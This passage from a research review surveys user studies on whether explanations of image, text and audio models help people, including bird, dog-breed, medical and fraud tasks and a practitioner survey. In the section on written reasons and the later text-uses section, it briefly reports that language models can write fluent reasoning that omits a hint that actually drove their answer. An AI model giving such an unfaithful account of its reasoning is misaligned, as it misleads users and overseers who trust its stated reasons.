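Studies of internal features weaken the claim that images dominate explainability, and judging the field by its heatmaps would overstate the lead of images. Research on circuits began with image networks, but SAEs spread from language models to image models, and language researchers have most of the shared resources. Aparin and colleagues list ready-made SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, as well as SAEBench, which covers more than 200 SAEs. Most of the 138 studies in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey also concern language. Language's exact share is unclear because nobody seems to have counted SAE studies in all three domains, and the survey of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR did not divide its mechanistic interpretability papers by type of input.

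Research on speech models is still far behind research on image and language models, though it is easy to miss. For example, the AudioSAE paper names a study of music as the only earlier use of SAEs on audio, but *From Black Box to Biomarker* had already applied them to speech in 2025. Speech researchers now borrow explanation methods from language as well as vision, but they have been slower to adopt the tests that exposed those methods' weaknesses.

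## Studies with users and reports from practice

An explanation can be faithful to a model without helping the person who reads it. To measure usefulness, researchers give people a task, such as spotting a model's mistakes, and compare how well they do with and without explanations. Other studies ask people which explanation they prefer. Preference is easier to measure, but people can prefer an explanation that makes them perform worse.

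### Spotting an image model's mistakes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on 950 online workers, 50 in each of 19 studies. Two were heatmaps, which came from Grad-CAM and BagNet. Grad-CAM explains a network that has already been trained, while BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image, so its heatmaps are part of how it reaches its answer. The other two explanations came from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, networks that compare a photograph with prototypes, which are patches of training images that the network treats as typical of a class.

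In the first task, participants saw one prediction of a bird's species, with its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about birds.

| Explanation | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
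| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants believed most predictions, whether right or wrong. Grad-CAM users correctly judged 72.4% of the right predictions but only 32.8% of the wrong ones. Given equal numbers of each, they would have judged 52.6% correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

In the second task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the model's own answer was right, Grad-CAM users picked it 71.2% of the time, compared with 54.5% for ProtoPNet, 45.6% for BagNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, Grad-CAM users picked the correct species 26.4% of the time.

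The heatmaps may still have been faithful despite that drop, because when a model prefers the wrong species, a faithful explanation shows the evidence for that species. When Kim and colleagues asked which species the model had chosen, Grad-CAM users got 53.6% right on the same kind of photograph. But the heatmaps still give very little help to a person trying to catch the model's mistakes.

The BagNet result is more surprising, because BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap and participants only had to find the reddest of four. They identified the model's choice 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. A heatmap can therefore be too hard to read even when it comes directly from the model's calculation.

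HIVE had no group without explanations. With the class names hidden, such a group could only have guessed, so the researchers compared their results with chance. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE hides the strength of each match between photograph and prototype, and that it groups the prototypes by class, though many of these models do not. This objection weakens the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree more than those for Grad-CAM.

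Participants still wanted explanations. They would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

### Heatmaps against similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a group that saw no explanations. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly. The researchers had slightly altered the remaining third to fool the classifier.

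One group received nothing more. Two groups also saw a heatmap of the classifier, one group from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that give the classifier the most confidence in its label. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class.

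| What participants saw | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Plus Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Plus Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Plus a heatmap of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Plus three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did about equally well with the three heatmaps, and significantly better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. A likely reason is that many breeds look alike, so three photographs of the wrong breed can make a wrong label look convincing.

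These photographs were deliberately harder than usual, so Nguyen and colleagues also calculated accuracy without the altered ones, weighting the rest by how often each kind occurs in the full collection. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people shown heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time.

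The gain over the automatic rule was about 6 to 8 percentage points for all three heatmaps, including the one that ignored the classifier. Since that heatmap contained no information about the model, at least part of the benefit must have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the classifier. On dog breeds, people did worse than the automatic rule with or without a heatmap.

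Both teams compared their results with scores based on whether a heatmap overlaps the object. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between these scores and participants' confidence in a prediction, and Nguyen and colleagues found a poor correlation with how well people performed. Overlap with object boxes, though convenient for testing, is therefore a poor guide to whether a heatmap will help people.

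*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) proposes a new way to choose similar examples for people without technical training, but still reports a gap between the quality of the explanations and people's trust in them.

### Predicting what an image model will do

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, in experiments with 1,150 online workers. Participants first studied photographs with the model's answers and, in most groups, an explanation. They then predicted the model's answers for new photographs without explanations, so that an explanation could not give the answer away.

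The experiments covered three tasks, with about 30 people per group. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, another sorted leaves that laypeople find hard to tell apart, and the third had misclassified half of the ImageNet photographs in its task. A control group saw heatmaps that highlighted whatever stood out in the photograph and did not depend on the model.

The score is a group's average accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations. For example, Grad-CAM users predicted the husky classifier's output correctly 82.5% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the group without explanations, so Grad-CAM's score is 82.5/61.6 = 1.34. A score below 1 means that people did worse with the explanation.

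| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM was the best method on the husky classifier and the worst on the ImageNet mistakes, where none of the explanation methods did better than having no explanation. The husky classifier had one simple fault, which a heatmap reveals by highlighting the background. When a model mistakes one object for another, a heatmap that covers the object does not show which of its features caused the mistake.

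Colin and colleagues name SmoothGrad as the most useful method overall. The scores above do not clearly support this, since Grad-CAM has the higher simple average (1.11 against 1.09), but the groups are too small for such differences to mean much. Their more important finding is that none of the faithfulness measures they tried predicted which methods would help people. The complexity of a heatmap and the difficulty of telling which feature it pointed to were better predictors of failure.

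### Highlighted words and written reasons

Words are easier to read than patches of colour. The best result for highlighted words comes from an early experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which online workers deleted words that a text classifier should ignore. The classifier then performed better on new web pages. But the workers were repairing a model, which is a different task from deciding whether to believe one of its answers.

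In a question-answering experiment, 136 people judged explanations produced by Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, ChatGPT and other people. They found the human highlighting more helpful than the machine highlighting, but the more they trusted the model and its explanations, the worse they did on the task. The researchers suggest that an explanation people find helpful can do harm when the AI's answer is wrong.

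Written reasons carry a particular risk of misleading readers. A language model that has followed a professor's mistaken hint can argue fluently for the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. A reader who finds the argument helpful is then more likely to accept that answer.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) asked people to think aloud while they used explanations on two prediction tasks. Explanations that scored features did not improve their decisions and made them rely too much on the AI. Participants who overrode the AI drew on their intuitions about the likely outcome, which features mattered and what AI is bad at. This suggests that an explanation helps most when the user knows enough to disagree with it, which would also fit the contrast between everyday objects and dog breeds.

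### Preferences for images, text, audio and heartbeats

In *How Can I Explain This to You* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues compared explanation styles across four kinds of input. They collected 4,970 choices from 455 online workers. For each choice, workers saw an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and picked the explanation they thought was better.

The researchers trained a separate convolutional network for each task:

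- naming the object in a small photograph, with ten possible classes
- judging whether a tweet was positive or negative
- recognising one of ten spoken words in a one-second recording
- classifying heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity

One explanation showed the training examples that the network represented most similarly to the input. The others marked parts of the input itself. Anchor, for instance, looks for a few words or image regions that are enough to determine the prediction. For audio, participants listened to the recording while watching a video of its waveform, with the explanation drawn on it and a bar moving across.

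The table shows how often participants chose each method when it was one of the two options. The margins of error range from 2.5 to 5.3 percentage points. A dash means the researchers did not test the method on that kind of input, because adapting it was difficult.

| Explanation | Images | Text | Audio | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
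| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |

Every choice has one winner and one loser, so each column averages 50%, and a method's rate depends on which methods it was compared with. SHAP did much better on text than elsewhere, but on text it was compared with Anchor and with examples, which were unpopular, and not with Grad-CAM++.

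Four of the methods appear in the columns for images, audio and heartbeats, and they rank in the same order in each. The faithfulness tests showed far less agreement between kinds of input, although the gap here between Grad-CAM++ and saliency maps is within the margin of error for audio and heartbeats. Participants looked at pictures in all three cases, because the researchers had drawn the sound and the heartbeat as curves, so the agreement may reflect how people read pictures more than how audio models behave.

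The exception was text, where LIME won. Jeyakumar and colleagues report that the nearest training examples for a photograph usually showed a similar object in a similar position, while the nearest examples for a tweet could seem unrelated to it. LIME's coloured words mostly matched people's own sense of which words were positive or negative, which probably helped.

### What a preference can show

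In NeurIPS's published reviews of *How Can I Explain This to You* (2020), one reviewer argued that the study measured which explanations people agree with rather than how good the explanations are. The reviewer recommended asking participants to guess the model's answer, with a control group that saw no explanation. Colin and colleagues later used a similar design. The reviewer also doubted that an average person could make sense of a heatmap drawn on a waveform, and so was not surprised that examples were popular for waveform data.

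Another reviewer asked whether SHAP would have done better with different colours or a higher resolution. This is hard to rule out, because participants judged the method and its display together. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) treat generating an explanation and presenting it as separate steps, and complain that developers often treat presentation as an afterthought.

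Participants may also have voted against faithful explanations. Jeyakumar and colleagues observed that the heatmaps sometimes highlighted the sky around an aeroplane, or parts of a recording that contained no speech. They suggest that people dislike explanations that highlight parts they consider unimportant. But some image classifiers do rely on the background, and detectors of synthetic voices do rely on silence, so an explanation that exposed either fault might well lose votes.

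Nguyen and colleagues' experiment is a rough test of whether the explanation people prefer for images helps or harms their performance. Its similar photographs came from the same kind of calculation as the preferred explanation, a search for neighbours in the last convolutional layer. People who saw them scored 3.6 percentage points higher on ImageNet than people without explanations, but 4.5 points lower on dog breeds.

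Similar examples also raise a privacy problem, because they show one person's data to another. This matters more for a patient's voice recording or heart trace than for photographs of ships, and Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that developers must make sure the examples do not identify anyone.

### What listeners have judged

In the audio part of that survey, participants both listened and looked. In Paissan and colleagues' study, 15 people instead listened to the isolated sounds that supported the classifier's answers. The version of the method they rated highest did worse on a faithfulness test.

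Neither study measured performance, because participants didn't have to use the explanations to complete a task. In an experiment closer to those with images, all listeners would receive a recording and the classifier's answer, half would also hear the isolated sound, and everyone would judge whether the answer was right. The experiment should include speech as well as environmental sounds.

### Why the effects are hard to combine

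A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. One that compared images, text and audio would need a similar outcome for each, but these studies measure different things. Kim and colleagues compare people's performance with chance, Nguyen and colleagues compare it with that of people who saw no explanation, and Jeyakumar and colleagues compare one explanation with another. The 71.2% success rate in the first study and the 70.9% preference in the last are therefore not comparable, even though the numbers are close.

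Even within images, Grad-CAM scored 1.34, 1.10 and 0.90, helping a lot on one task and doing slight harm on another. The average of 1.11 wrongly suggests a modest benefit everywhere. A comparison of data types would also have to separate the effect of the data from that of the task, just as comparisons of faithfulness must separate the effect of the data from that of the network.

### Heatmaps for doctors and scores for fraud analysts

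Medicine is the most prominent field for these methods. Sun, Akman and Schuller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Medical Applications*, review more than 100 recent papers on medical images, audio and combinations of data types. They argue that doctors have to evaluate the grounds for a diagnosis, and may doubt a model's recommendations and use it less if they can't see its grounds. They add that it is hard to assign blame for an error when nobody can trace how the model made it. These are good reasons to want explanations, but they don't establish that heatmaps meet the need.

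Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, searched for studies that had shown explanations to medical professionals. They found 5,295 records from 2018 to 2023, of which 42 studies qualified. Images were the most common type of data and heatmaps the most common type of explanation.

Few of the 42 studies tested their results for statistical significance, and many assessed one explanation method without comparing it with anything. Babakov and colleagues conclude that this has made the field too optimistic. They also distinguish real tasks, in which a doctor uses the explanation to help decide a patient's case, from proxy tasks, in which the doctor only gives an opinion of the system. A radiologist who calls a heatmap clinically relevant has judged its plausibility, but may not diagnose more accurately with it.

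Doctors have tried medical heatmaps in studies, so the heatmaps are past the proposal stage, but these studies don't amount to routine hospital use.

AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a trial with Feedzai, a fraud detection company. Professional fraud analysts reviewed past online purchases whose true status was known. They saw either the model's prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a method for tree-based models. None of the explanations improved the analysts' average performance over the prediction alone. The data were transaction records, so the result may not carry over to scans or speech, but it shows that users' expertise alone doesn't make an explanation useful.

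### Uses with text and speech

Written reasoning is the clearest case of an explanation in everyday use. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, shows users the reasoning that its R1 model writes before answering. Other uses of explanations with text are at an earlier stage. Repairing a classifier by deleting words worked in an experiment. Researchers have also developed a method for tracing an answer back through a model's intermediate steps and tested it on sets of questions.

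The wide use of written reasoning does not show that it is faithful. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023, well before DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, that it can omit hints that influenced the answer.

The earlier speech examples are research proposals at various stages. Researchers have used attribution and sparse autoencoders to examine models that detect Parkinson's disease from the voice. A doctor would need evidence that these explanations improve diagnosis before using them for that purpose.

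For synthetic voices, Taylor and colleagues' scores for individual speech sounds should be easier for an investigator to read than a spectrogram. But no one has yet tested whether removing those sounds changes the detector's output, so the evidence doesn't yet support presenting the scores as the reason a recording was called fake.

Diagnosing transcription errors is closest to practical engineering, because developers can act on the explanation directly. Glazer and colleagues used this approach to address Whisper's repeated phrases, and Aparin and colleagues used it to address noise that Whisper treated as speech, though this made its Chinese transcripts worse. Unlike doctors and investigators, engineers can run the altered model on new recordings and see at once whether the explanation led to an improvement.

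### How 34 users of explanation methods chose them

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who work with explanations. Of 43 respondents, 34 had used methods that explain a finished model, and the other nine had used only models people can read directly. The 34 described a recent project and could give several answers to most questions.

Their main reasons for choosing a method were that it was easy to implement or well documented (18 of 34 people, 52.9%) and that it was popular (16, 47.1%). Only 10 (29.4%) cited rigorous research behind it. Feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation, used by 24 of the 34, who between them reported 16 different techniques.

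When asked how they checked explanations, fifteen people said they compared them with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility. Twelve used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Eight did not check whether the explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Fifteen said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation.

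Yet 26 of the 34 said that the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who find explanations useful may be more willing to answer a survey about them, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. HIVE's participants also valued explanations that often failed to help them. But about half of the 34 were debugging or improving a model, and they had a sounder basis for saying that the explanation helped if the model worked better after a repair.

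A sample of 34 people is too small to give reliable percentages. Even if they had been chosen at random from all practitioners, the true share who choose a method because it is easy to implement could be anywhere from about 37% to 69%. The counts for ease and popularity differ by only two people. The sample was also not typical of practice, since 24 of the 34 worked at universities and only six in industry, where deadlines, regulations and customers may lead to different choices.

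Still, 15 of the 34 people surveyed who had direct experience of these methods did not know how to check an explanation, so the difficulty is not confined to beginners. The published answers don't distinguish between images, text and speech, so they cannot show whether people working with speech, who have less evidence to guide them, find the choice harder.
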